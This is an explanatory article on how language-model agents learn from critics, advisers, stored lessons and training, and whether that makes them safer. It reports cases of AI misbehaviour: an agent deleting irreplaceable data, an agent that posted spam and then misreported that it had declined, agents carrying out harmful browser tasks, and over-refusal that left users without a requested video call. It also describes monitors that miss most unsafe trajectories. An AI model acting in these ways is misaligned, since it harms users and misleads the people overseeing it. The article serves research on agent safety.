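# How language-model agents learn from feedback, critique and teaching, and whether it makes them safer

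## What it means for a language-model agent to learn from others

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task in several steps, using tools or acting on an environment. The model only produces text. Software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as clicking on a web page or running a command, and returns the results to the model. Developers train the model before release, but the agent's behaviour can keep changing afterwards in response to comments on its work, lessons from earlier tasks, demonstrations by a stronger model, or play against an opposing model.

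When people learn from others, psychologists call it social learning. *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) surveys how much of it machine learning has reproduced. The survey follows the psychologist Michael Tomasello in dividing social learning into imitation, where the learner copies someone; instruction, where an expert teaches; and collaboration, where nobody in the group is an expert and the members work the problem out together. Researchers mostly judge these methods by whether the agent completes more tasks, so whether it also becomes safer has to be measured separately.

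### Agents, trajectories and feedback

An agent works on a task in a loop. The model reads the instruction and the history so far, then either calls a tool or gives its final answer. If it calls a tool, the environment runs the call and adds the result to the history, and the loop repeats. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's thoughts, actions and observations on that task. Anyone who wants to correct the agent usually needs the trajectory, because the final answer alone rarely shows which step went wrong.

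The simplest feedback on a trajectory is a number. In reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher rewards more likely, an agent might receive a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 for a failed one. These numbers rank attempts but don't show why one failed. Hillier and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pupil who writes 18 + 17 = 25. A teacher can mark the sum wrong, supply the answer 35, or point out that the pupil forgot to carry the ten, but only the last of these helps much with the next sum.

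Verbal feedback is feedback in sentences. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) include sentences from the agent itself, a person, another model or a tool, so an error message counts. They order the training methods that use it by how much of the wording each keeps. The methods range from training the model on the whole critique to reducing a judgement to a preference between two answers, which is much easier to collect in bulk. Tayal and colleagues warn, however, that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately, including the wrong ones.

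### Who supplies the lesson

The methods differ in who supplies the lesson and where the system keeps it. *A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents*, by Liu, Bai and colleagues, lists four sources of feedback: the agent itself, outside tools and models, other agents, and humans. A slightly finer list is more useful for questions of safety, as an invented example helps to show.

Suppose someone tells an agent to free disk space on a laptop. The agent lists the largest folders, deletes one and reports that 40 gigabytes are now free. It has completed the task, but it has also deleted the only copy of the owner's research data. A second model reads the trajectory and writes, "ask before deleting files that have no backup".

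That second model is a critic, a model that comments in words on another's work, and the agent that receives the comment is the actor. Developers sometimes train a critic specially for the job. But the same lesson could have reached the actor by other routes:

- The model itself could reread its trajectory and write the sentence, as happens in Reflexion, a method from 2023.
- A teacher, meaning a stronger model or a skilled person, could demonstrate the task properly: look for a backup, find none, ask the owner.
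- Peers, other agents of roughly equal ability, could object when the actor proposes the deletion.
- An opponent could keep inventing clean-up jobs with irreplaceable files hidden in them until the actor stops deleting them. When models, or copies of one model, learn by playing opposed roles like this, the training is called self-play.
- The user could complain.

Who supplies the feedback matters because each supplier can know different things. An actor that overlooked the missing backup may well overlook it again on rereading. Tayal and colleagues note that self-correction gets worse when the source of the critique shares the blind spots of the model that made the error. The laptop's owner knows what the folder was worth, but owners see few trajectories, and Liu and colleagues point out that continuous human monitoring is often impractical.

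### Where the lesson stays

The critic's feedback can end up in the current prompt, in an external memory or in the model's weights. Tayal and colleagues base their whole classification on a closely related point, that the same feedback has different effects depending on when it arrives in the agent's lifecycle.

Software can add a critic's feedback to the current prompt, which is the text the model reads before it produces its next output. For example, it might append "ask before deleting files that have no backup". This saves the folder if the critic commented on the plan before the command ran, but a later comment can only protect the next folder. The model itself does not change, so the sentence is lost when the session ends and the same agent starts without it the next day.

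**External memory.** This is a store of text outside the model, from which software fetches entries into the prompt. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe the process formally. From a trajectory τ and the feedback r on it, the system distils a short entry E and adds it to the memory M. When a new task x arrives, the system selects the entries that seem relevant, M(x), and the model's output is

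y = π([x; M(x)])

where π is the model, unchanged, and the square brackets mean that it reads the task and the fetched entries together. An entry of this kind, a short lesson or procedure from a past trajectory, is a stored experience. Some systems fill the memory in advance and then freeze it, while others keep adding entries during use.

The critic's sentence suits storage because it makes sense by itself. "You should have asked first" would not. Hillier and colleagues describe a robot system that rewrites each correction to make sense out of context before storing it. The stored sentence lasts until somebody edits or removes it, and other agents can use it if they share the store. But it can affect what an agent does only when the software fetches it. The agents of Zhao and colleagues fetched three entries at each step. A request to reset a test database may not look much like a request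 to free disk space. The software then doesn't fetch the lesson that would have stopped the agent, and the agent wipes the database.

**The weights** are the model's internal numbers, and only training changes them. Developers first turn the critic's comment into training examples. One format joins the task, the comment and a corrected attempt. Another presents two trajectories, one where the agent deletes and one where it asks, and marks the second as better. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher model's outputs or probabilities. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with the comment in its context. Training on many such examples changes the weights so that the agent is more likely to ask.

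Once training has changed the weights, the software has nothing to fetch, and the change affects every later task until further training alters it. The change is also much harder to inspect, because the weights contain no separate entry that an engineer can read and delete, as they could with a stored memory. The lesson may also be broader or narrower than the critic meant. The agent might now ask permission to empty the recycle bin, or it might ask before deleting folders but still delete databases without asking.

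### How researchers measure task success and safety

Task success is usually the share of tasks the agent completes. Liu and colleagues call this outcome-based evaluation and contrast it with process-based evaluation, which also scores the steps the agent takes. In the laptop example, a test that checked only the free space would give the agent full marks no matter how it freed the space.

For safety the commonest figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the agent carries out. Higher is worse. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, give a formula for chat models:

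ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here y is a harmful behaviour, the xᵢ are N test prompts meant to elicit it, f(xᵢ) is the model's reply, and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if not. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the agent declines. The two rates need not add up to 100%, since an agent can accept a harmful task and then fail at it. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests.

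Five benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, come up repeatedly in this field. The figures for ToolEmu below come from *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), the description of BrowserART from *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), and the household tasks from *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024).

| Benchmark | What it tests | Size |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Whether a chat model produces harmful content, such as malware or harassment | 510 behaviours |
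| ToolEmu | Risky tool use, with a language model imitating the tools | 144 cases, 36 environments |
| BrowserART | Harmful tasks in a web browser, such as phishing, fraud and defamation | 100 tasks |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Tool use across 8 kinds of risk, from leaked data to physical harm | 2,000 cases, 349 environments |
| SafeAgentBench | Household tasks for a simulated robot | 450 hazardous tasks, 300 safe ones |

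These tests don't all measure the same thing. BrowserART and HarmBench cover misuse, where the request is harmful and the agent should refuse it. The laptop owner's request was reasonable, so measuring refusals would not have caught the error. Agent-SafetyBench does include such cases. One of its ten failure modes is ignoring an implicit risk, for instance by switching off every fire alarm. A lesson could therefore improve an agent's score on misuse without preventing accidents, or the reverse. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) adds that existing benchmarks tend to cover obvious, well-anticipated failures and leave rare ones untested.

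Reading thousands of trajectories by hand is slow, so most of the published figures come from an automatic judge, a model that labels answers or trajectories as correct, safe or unsafe. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) compares 17 agent-safety benchmarks, 14 of which use a language model as evaluator. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as a judge on 200 trajectories and found it right 75.5% of the time. They then trained a small model on 4,000 trajectories that people had labelled, and it reached 91.5%.

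A judge's errors can distort both the measured unsafe rate and the measured improvement. If a judge with 75.5% accuracy errs equally often on safe and unsafe trajectories, an agent that never did anything unsafe would get an unsafe rate of 24.5%, and a true fall from 40% to 30% would be measured as about five points. At 91.5% accuracy, the same fall would be measured as about eight points. Accuracy varies with the benchmark and the judge's instructions, and Zhao and colleagues, who also used GPT-4o, report that its verdicts correlate strongly with human ones on their tests. Even so, a difference of two or three points between two methods is weak evidence that one is safer.

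Results also depend on the scoring method. Yin and colleagues scored hazardous household tasks in two ways, by checking the final state of the simulator and by having GPT-4 read the agent's plan. One agent design completed 60% of the tasks by the simulator check and 38% by GPT-4's reading, while another completed 54% and 69%. Mazeika and colleagues found that the allowed reply length alone could change an attack success rate by up to 30% under older scoring methods that searched for set phrases. An agent's reply can also misrepresent what it did. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) records an agent that posted spam and then declined to do so in its final message.

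### Why a more capable agent may not be a safer one

Skills that an agent learns for useful tasks will often work for harmful ones too. An agent that has learned to fill in web forms reliably, for example, can fill them in for a fraudster. Giving a model tools can also make it less cautious than it is in conversation. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that direct requests from the BrowserART benchmark had an attack success rate of 12% against GPT-4o in chat and 74% when it worked as a browser agent. Zhao and colleagues measured 37% with a different agent built on the same model, so such figures are comparable only within one study. They also found that lessons from entirely harmless tasks raised that rate.

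An agent can appear safe because it is incompetent. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, an agent design called CoELA refused none of the detailed hazardous tasks, yet it completed fewer of them than any of the other eight designs. It also left 96% of the long multi-step tasks unfinished, which suggests that it was bad at the work. Teaching such an agent to plan would probably raise its risk rate without changing its willingness to do harm. Mazeika and colleagues guard against this problem by counting any clear attempt, so a model that writes a faulty program for recording someone's keystrokes still fails the test. Benchmarks that check only the final state of the environment can count a failed attempt as safe behavior.

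An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so a safety figure means little without a figure for success on harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues saw this trade-off when they let agents store their own refusals of harmful requests. The stored refusals kept the attack success rate down, but success on harmless tasks fell noticeably. The researchers interpreted the fall as a sign of over-refusal, which is plausible, but lower success is only indirect evidence that the agents were refusing the tasks.

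Capability and safety can improve together. Among the 16 agents that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024, the stronger ones generally scored as safer, from 18.8% safe for a small Qwen model to 59.8% for Claude 3 Opus. Refusal does not explain the whole difference, because on tasks with a safe solution the agents with good safety scores were about as helpful as the rest. Zhao and colleagues' 2026 results are more mixed. Before any learning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate of their seven models on BrowserART, at 17%, and the small Qwen3-8B had the highest, at 65%. On the household tasks the order was reversed, with Claude at 30.1% and Qwen3-8B at 15.6%. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the small model may have botched more of the hazardous plans.

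## Critics that comment on an agent's work

For a task x, an actor model π produces a first attempt, y = π(x). A critic model Q reads the task and the attempt and writes a comment, c = Q(x, y). The actor then uses the task, its first attempt and the comment to produce a revised attempt, y′ = π(x, y, c). The two models can repeat this loop for several rounds, and the loop doesn't change either model's weights.

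The attempt may be a whole computer program, an agent's full trajectory, or one action that the agent is about to take. Commenting on single actions takes more computation, because the critic has to run at every step, but the comment can stop a deletion or a payment before it happens. The loop also needs a stopping rule, so the critic often adds a verdict, correct or incorrect, to its advice. Such a critic has to judge attempts as well as suggest improvements, and it may do only one of these well.

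### Models that criticise themselves

The method goes back to two systems from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which the same model does the work and comments on it. In Self-Refine, the model repeatedly rewrites an answer using its own comments. In Reflexion, an agent writes reflections on what it has done so far and uses them in later attempts at the same task. Both systems were easy to adopt because neither needs any training.

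They were also unreliable. Jie Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that such loops can make answers worse when no outside information enters them. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem on CodeContests, a set of hard competitive programming problems. The actor was Qwen2.5-Coder, a 2024 coding model. The table gives the share of problems it solved with different kinds of feedback, and the shares of all problems whose answers went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The last two rows are for CTRL, a critic that Xie and colleagues trained for this task.

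| Feedback to the actor | Solved (%) | Wrong to right (%) | Right to wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Its own comments | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Raw test results | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| Its own comments, written after seeing test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| CTRL critic, one round | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| CTRL critic, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |

When the model revised programs using only its own comments, it fixed some and broke nearly as many. Using only test results worked little better. But when the model saw the test results and then wrote a comment explaining them, it solved about 50% more problems than it had without feedback. So the model could explain an error well enough once the tests had shown that there was one.

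Agents have the same difficulty. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Lighthouse of Language*, tried self-criticism with Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, in three simulated environments: an online shop, a set of school science experiments and a crafting game. The agent's average score fell from 12.65 to 10.19 out of 100, and its score in the shop from 13.49 to 1.50. Three rounds of Reflexion also lowered the average slightly.

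These models are weak by current standards, but the problem also appears in stronger ones. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi K3, a 2026 model from Moonshot AI, on questions that require combining evidence from several passages. Kimi K3 answered 38.56% correctly without a critic and 30.19% when a second copy of itself served as its critic. The small Qwen3-4B gained from its own comments when it searched Wikipedia, rising from 10.38% to 16.06%, but may have lost a little on household tasks.

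Xie and colleagues offer a simple way to see why. Let p be the chance that the current attempt is right. Call the chance that a right attempt stays right after a comment k, for "kept", and the chance that a wrong attempt becomes right f, for "fixed". The next attempt is then right with probability

p′ = p·k + (1 − p)·f

After a comment from the weak simulated critic, a right answer stays right 70% of the time (k = 0.7) and a wrong answer becomes right 15% of the time (f = 0.15). One comment would raise the accuracy of an actor that is right 10% of the time to 20.5%. It would lower the accuracy of an actor that is right 90% of the time to 64.5%, because most of that actor's answers are already right and can only be made worse. Repeated comments would move both actors towards 33%. With the stronger simulated critic (k = 0.9, f = 0.3), they would settle at 75%.

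A critic that helps with hard tasks may need to withhold comments on easy ones. When GPT-4o commented on Qwen2.5-Coder's work for five rounds, success on CodeContests rose from 7.88% to 12.48%. On MBPP+, a set of basic exercises that the model mostly solved already, success fell from 77.83% to 74.60%.

### Rewarding a critic for the actor's next attempt

It is hard to say what makes a comment good, and people asked to score thousands of them would disagree, so CTRL scores the actor's revision instead. The critic comments on a program, the actor revises it, and a computer runs the revised program against a set of tests. The score R(y′) is 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Training keeps the actor fixed and looks for the critic that maximises the average of R(y′).

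Starting this training from scratch would be slow, because most comments don't help. Xie and colleagues therefore first have the model write comments with hints. If a program passes, the hint is to be brief and positive. If it fails completely, the hint is to start again, and if it fails partially, the hint is the exact error message. They then train the critic to produce the same comments without the hints. After this training, the critic formatted its comments properly and judged programs more accurately, but its comments fixed 3.52% of the programs and broke 3.03%, so hardly any more problems were solved.

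The improvement came from reinforcement learning. For each program that the actor has written, whether or not it works, the critic writes a group of comments, and the actor makes one revision for each comment. The training then compares each comment with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose that the critic writes four comments and only one of them leads to a working program. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the useful comment scores about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Training makes the first more likely and the rest less so. If all four revisions succeed, or all four fail, the group teaches the critic nothing. The researchers also tried a more usual method, in which another network learns to predict how good a comment is, but its predictions were too noisy and training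 became unstable.

The last rows of the table above show that after one round, the trained critic did as well as the model that was given the test results, even though the critic was not. After five rounds, success reached 16.24%, about double the original rate. When GPT-4o, a stronger model that the critic had not trained with, wrote the programs, the critic raised success from 20.61% to 25.45%.

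The gains were smaller on LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent programming problems. The trained critic raised GPT-4o's score from 32.32% to 34.11% in five rounds, while an untrained Qwen2.5-Coder critic raised it to 35.54%. The trained critic also made programs time out more often, which its designers hadn't asked for. With Qwen2.5-Coder as the actor, 16.61% of the programs on LiveCodeBench ran out of time after a comment, up from 10.54% before. More programs passed overall, so the trade was a good one by that measure, but the reward covers only whether programs pass the tests.

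### Judging an attempt and advising on it

Many earlier critics learned by imitating comments whose verdicts were correct. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B this way on about 10,000 examples and tested it on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, up from 51.8% before training. But when the actor revised its work using the critic's advice, its success rate rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%.

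Tang and colleagues read the comments to find out why. The critic often reached the right verdict through poor reasoning. Where it located an error, it tended to restate the problem or give vague suggestions, and an actor can't do much with either. They then trained the critic with a reward in two parts:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right) + λ × (share of revised answers that are right)

The second part of the reward, weighted by λ, counts only when the first attempt was wrong and the critic correctly said so. Training began with λ = 0, which rewards only verdicts and takes less compute because the actor doesn't have to produce revisions, and then switched to λ = 1. Success after revision rose to 18.5% in the first phase and 21.2% in the second. Better judging therefore produced over half of the gain, provided that the critic learned it by reinforcement and not by imitation. For an actor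 that already reasoned at length, success rose from 49.1% to 55.1% in the first phase and 56.3% in the second, though the second phase added nothing on the previous year's competition.

Rewarding a critic only for the actor's revision, as CTRL does, can fail in the opposite way. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics for school mathematics with several rewards of this kind. A critic rewarded for a correct final answer became too cautious. It learned to leave correct answers alone, but it also left many wrong ones alone. A critic given a reward of 1 for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for preserving a right one became too aggressive and led the actor to change correct answers. In each case, training improved the critic's judgement of one kind of answer and worsened its judgement of the other.

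This happens because a reward based on the revision reaches the verdict only indirectly. An actor may ignore a false alarm and keep its correct answer, and the critic then earns full reward for a wrong verdict. Critique-RL deals with this by training the critic in two stages:

- In stage one, the critic earns a reward when its verdict on the first attempt matches the known answer. The actor's revision doesn't count.
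- In stage two, the critic earns a reward when the revision is right, plus a smaller reward, weighted at 0.2, for a correct verdict. A penalty discourages it from drifting far from the critic that came out of stage one.

The new critic raised success on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 45.74% to 58.40% with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. CTRL's training method reached 53.86% in the same set-up. The new critic's verdicts were right 85.20% of the time, compared with 71.42% for CTRL's. Compared with using no critic, it raised success by an average of 9.02 points on three sets of problems similar to the training data and 5.70 points on two unfamiliar sets.

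The evidence for the exact order of the stages is weaker than the evidence for rewarding verdicts at all. In tests with a smaller model, leaving out stage one lowered the score by only 1.0 point on MATH and 2.8 on another set. Removing everything that protected the verdicts in stage two lowered the scores by 1.3 and 3.2 points. Teaching the critic to judge and keeping later training from undoing that therefore seem about equally important.

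All these comparisons raise the question of whether a critic is worth the extra computation. One round with a critic takes three model calls: an attempt, a comment and a revision. The system could instead use three calls to make independent attempts and choose the most common answer. Xi and colleagues compared the two methods and found that using a critic gave better results for the same amount of computation.

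### Critics for agents

An agent takes many steps and may not be able to undo them, whereas an actor can revise a program or the answer to a mathematics problem without consequences, and a computer can check the result. Yang and colleagues built Critique-Guided Improvement for agents. At each step the actor proposes five possible actions. The critic comments on whether each action contributes to the task, whether the environment allows it and whether it wastes steps, then grades it and suggests a change. The actor reads the comments and chooses what to do.

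Their critic learned by imitation, so its success is surprising given the results of Tang and colleagues. The training examples probably explain the difference. GPT-4 wrote the comments with access to an expert's trajectory for the same task, and the researchers kept only comments from runs in which the actor went on to succeed. The critic was therefore trained on expert knowledge of these tasks that the actor lacked. With this critic, the untrained Llama-3-8B agent's average score rose from 12.65 to 61.44, compared with 32.28 with GPT-4o as critic and 23.64 with a scoring model that ranked the five actions without commenting on them.

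These results call for some caution because Yang and colleagues trained and tested the critic in the same three environments. They also say they drew their training tasks for the science environment from that benchmark's test set, so the score there may be too high.

The critic helped much less once the actor had improved. After the researchers trained the actor on expert trajectories, it averaged 51.66 alone and 62.21 with the critic, a gain of about 11 points, compared with 49 for the untrained actor. On the shopping task, the trained actor did slightly worse with comments than without. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training had made the actor less able to use advice. When they also trained it on comments and the actions that followed, its average score rose to 74.20. Another possible explanation is that the critic had learned to correct mistakes that the actor no longer made.

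### Critics that go out of date

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, argue that a fixed critic's feedback goes out of date whenever the agent it comments on is still training. Early in training, the agent makes crude mistakes that a broad hint can correct. Its later mistakes are subtler and harder to find, but a critic trained on the early ones keeps giving hints that the agent no longer needs, and some may mislead it. They report that when they froze the critic, its comments became clearly less useful as the agent improved.

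ECHO trains the actor and the critic together. The actor attempts a task, and a separate reward model scores the attempt between 0 and 1. The critic receives the score and the trajectory and writes several different diagnoses. The actor tries again once for each diagnosis, and the reward model scores the new attempts. Training then updates the actor towards the better attempts and the critic towards the diagnoses that led to them. Because the score already rates the first attempt, the critic can concentrate on explaining why it went well or badly.

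A critic rewarded by the plain rise in score would gain as much from turning a very bad attempt into a slightly less bad one as from perfecting a nearly finished one. The second is usually harder. ECHO therefore uses the reward

r = ln[(1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η)]

where s₀ is the score before the comment, s₁ the score after it, and η a small constant that keeps the formula finite near a perfect score. With η = 0.05, for example, a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.41. A fall in the score earns the same amount with a minus sign, so the critic also loses when its advice does damage.

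Li and colleagues tested ECHO on web shopping, household tasks, science experiments and searching for answers. Qwen3-4B averaged 7.80 before training, 70.57 after ordinary reinforcement learning without a critic, and 77.85 after ECHO. The larger Qwen2.5-7B averaged 74.14 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 79.03 with ECHO. Qwen3-4B improved most on search, from 33.25 to 47.25. On household tasks, where the actor already did well, the gain was under four points.

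Most of the improvement therefore came from practice, and the critic added five to seven points. These comparisons are between ECHO and training with no critic, so they support having a critic during training more directly than they support updating it. The evidence for updating it comes from the separate experiment with the frozen critic.

### Advisers that learn from final outcomes

Developers often can't retrain the actor because another company owns it or training it costs too much. If the actor stays frozen, the kinds of mistakes it makes stop changing, and developers can train only the critic. Polezhaev and colleagues use this approach in Caddie, a method published in October 2026. They call their critics advisers because the critics suggest next steps during a task.

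To train the adviser, the software stops the frozen agent at a randomly chosen step of a task. The adviser reads everything so far and writes 16 alternative pieces of advice. For each one, the agent continues from that step to the end of the task with the advice in its prompt. The advice earns a reward of 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the adviser learns from comparing the rewards within the group, much as in CTRL. Nobody has to label individual steps as right or wrong, which helps because a step that looks useless may turn out to have been necessary exploration.

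The reward is noisy, since an agent can succeed in spite of bad advice and the researchers usually ran only one continuation for each piece of advice, but training still worked. When the adviser was in use, the agent chose when to ask for advice, up to three times per task. A trained adviser built on Qwen3-4B raised the success rate of an agent built on the same model from 21.56% to 46.88% on questions with the source passages supplied. When the agent had to search Wikipedia for the passages, success rose from 10.38% to 21.13%, and on household tasks it rose from 23.79% to 49.72%. Kimi K3, a far more capable model that had not been trained as an adviser, helped less in all three settings.

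The same advisers also helped agents they hadn't been trained with. With the passages supplied, three larger models gained between 9 and 13 points, including Kimi K3, which rose from 38.56% to 51.00%. With Wikipedia search, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 6.2 points, and the smaller gains could be due to chance. These tests limited the agents to 8,192 tokens, or several thousand words, which may have held back the larger models and left advisers more room to help.

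Results on unfamiliar tasks were more mixed. One adviser, trained only on Wikipedia questions, raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate in simulated shop customer service from 50.31% to 58.12%. The adviser trained with supplied passages seemed to lower the same model's success rate on difficult web searches from 48.83% to 44.53%, though the margins of error overlap.

Polezhaev and colleagues also trained an actor until it stopped improving, and only then trained an adviser for it. The actor scored 49.69% alone and 63.56% with the adviser. Training the two in sequence is another way to keep the advice from going out of date, as long as nobody trains the actor again.

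One weakness of training an adviser by rewarding the agent's final success is that, on a short task, the adviser could solve the problem and tell the agent the answer. This would still count as a gain in performance, but the adviser would be doing the agent's task instead of commenting on its work. Polezhaev and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend longer tasks that require tools.

### Whether critics make agents safer

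The training studies described so far measured only task performance, and Xie and colleagues list safety among the topics for future work. The results of these studies don't necessarily carry over to safety, because a critic learns what its reward covers. In the laptop example, a critic rewarded for gigabytes freed would not be rewarded for objecting when the agent deletes the research data. It might learn to recommend deleting the largest folder, and the results above suggest it would be good at getting the agent to follow its advice.

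Developers can instead tell a critic to look for danger. In *ATHENA*, Sadhu, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2024) tried this with models that are now old. Before each planned action ran, their critic, GPT-4-Turbo, judged whether it was safe. If the critic objected, the actor could choose another action. If the actor kept proposing the same unsafe one, the critic stopped the task. Another language model simulated the tools, so the actions could do no real harm. The researchers scored safety as the share of runs with little or no risk, and helpfulness as the share in which the agent safely did what the user wanted.

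| Actor | Safety, no critic | Safety, with critic | Helpfulness, no critic | Helpfulness, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.28 |

Safety rose and helpfulness fell for every actor. The test had only 30 cases, so the safety gain of 0.07 for GPT-3.5-Turbo amounts to about two cases and could easily be luck. The gain for Llama-3-70B amounts to about nine cases, which is harder to dismiss as luck. The loss of helpfulness is clearer than most of the safety gains. GPT-3.5-Turbo, for example, succeeded at about seven fewer tasks while acting safely in about two more.

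In one published example, a user asks for a secure and private video call with a colleague. The critic approves the call but objects to the agent's next step, on the grounds that voice commands may not handle the security settings. The agent tries to revise the step, can't find an action that answers the objection, and gives up. The evaluation would probably count this as safe, but the user doesn't get the call as requested.

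Sadhu and colleagues balanced safety and helpfulness better by also showing the actor two earlier trajectories from similar tasks, one safe and one unsafe. With these examples and no critic, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.68 for safety and 0.65 for helpfulness, both higher than with the critic alone. With both the examples and the critic, it scored 0.86 for safety and 0.48 for helpfulness. With the critic and randomly chosen examples, it scored 0.79 and 0.21, so the similarity of the tasks seems to matter, mainly for helpfulness. The examples may have shown the actor what an acceptable action looked like, which an objection alone doesn't do.

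GPT-4-Turbo was also the automatic judge in this experiment, which is a problem in principle because a judge is likely to approve actions that the same model approved as a critic. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of three people on the runs that combined examples and critic. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the safety scores were 0.74 between the model and the people and 0.76 among the people themselves. For helpfulness, the scores were only 0.38 and 0.44, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

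A newer study, *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found a much less reliable judge. It tested agents that control a robot in a simulated home. *SENTINEL* writes each safety rule as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually be true. One rule is that the microwave must never be on with metal inside. The system runs the agent several times, combines the runs into a branching tree, and checks every branch against the rules. When a branch breaks a rule, the system returns a counterexample, the exact state or sequence of steps where the violation occurred.

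Zhan and colleagues then used these counterexamples as feedback. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model from Anthropic, and could revise its behaviour up to three times. It received either the formal counterexamples or comments from Claude Opus 4.7 acting as a judge. Task success improved about equally, by 11.3 points with the counterexamples and 12.3 with the judge's comments. The share of safe runs rose by 10.8 points with the counterexamples and 5.2 with the comments, and the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose by 14.6 and 8.5 points respectively. The paper gives these gains as percentages, which are most naturally read as percentage points.

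The model's comments helped less because the model missed nearly 83% of the unsafe trajectories, either by calling them safe or by objecting to the wrong part. It recognised 95% of the safe ones as safe. In one test, a metal spoon was already in the microwave when the agent arrived. The agent never removed it in three attempts with the model's comments, but did so on the second attempt with the counterexamples.

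That result is far from the close agreement with people in the 2024 experiment, even though the judge was a much newer model. Differences between the tests could explain the gap. A tool call such as setting a car to 100 miles an hour on a busy road is obviously dangerous. In the spoon example, the judge has to connect a fact about the room with a later step that looks harmless. A critic's approval is therefore weak evidence of safety when the danger depends on the surroundings.

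The comparison favours the formal system in one respect, because it used the same rules to give feedback and to count violations. The agent therefore received precise information about what it was being tested on. Someone must also think of each hazard beforehand and write a formula for it, and the simulator must track the relevant facts, such as whether there is metal in the microwave. A rule would protect the laptop owner's research data only if somebody had thought to write one about backups. Zhan and colleagues say that their method detects violations in the runs it samples but can't guarantee that there are no others. Even with counterexamples, many runs probably remained unsafe, since the same model had behaved safely in only 55.0% of runs in the main tests.

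Researchers have also begun to reward critics for well-founded charges of dishonesty, such as pointing out that an agent has misreported its own work. The charges must be well founded because a critic rewarded for every accusation would learn to accuse honest agents too, much as the aggressive critics in Critique-RL learned to attack correct answers. It is easy to check whether an agent ran the tests it reported running, because a test run would appear in its trajectory. Establishing that an agent left something out in order to mislead is much harder, and a critic trained only on charges that a computer can verify may never learn to make that one.

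## Training an agent on written comments

A model trained with comments may not get better at answering without them. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, applied ordinary reinforcement learning to exchanges in which a model answers, receives a comment and answers again. The second answers improved, but the first answers, given before any comment, hardly changed.

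Training therefore has to teach the model to apply the lesson to the original task without being shown the comment. Developers can train the model to give the revised answer immediately, to predict the comment, or to match the output probabilities it would produce if the comment were in its prompt.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic made the first large use of written comments for safety. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers, so they wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

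The training started with a model that would help with any request. When a user asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The software then prompted the model to criticise its answer according to one of the principles, and the model wrote that breaking into the network would invade the neighbour's privacy. Next, the model rewrote the answer to advise against the idea. It went through this cycle four times, each time with a randomly chosen principle. Bai and colleagues then trained a fresh model on the original requests and the revised answers, without the criticism, and mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

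The next stage used comparisons instead of comments. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and another model chose the one that better fitted a principle. About 183,000 of these choices, together with people's judgements of helpfulness, trained a preference model, which scores answers. Reinforcement learning then used the score as the reward.

People who compared answers judged the final model less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm, and about as helpful. It also explained its objections, while the older models tended to refuse evasively. The comparison was slightly biased towards the final model, because the older labels had rewarded evasive replies and the new raters were told to prefer explanations. With too much training, the model became preachy or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

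The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful than the originals. For the largest models, asking for a revision without any criticism worked about as well. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from the instruction to remove harmful content.

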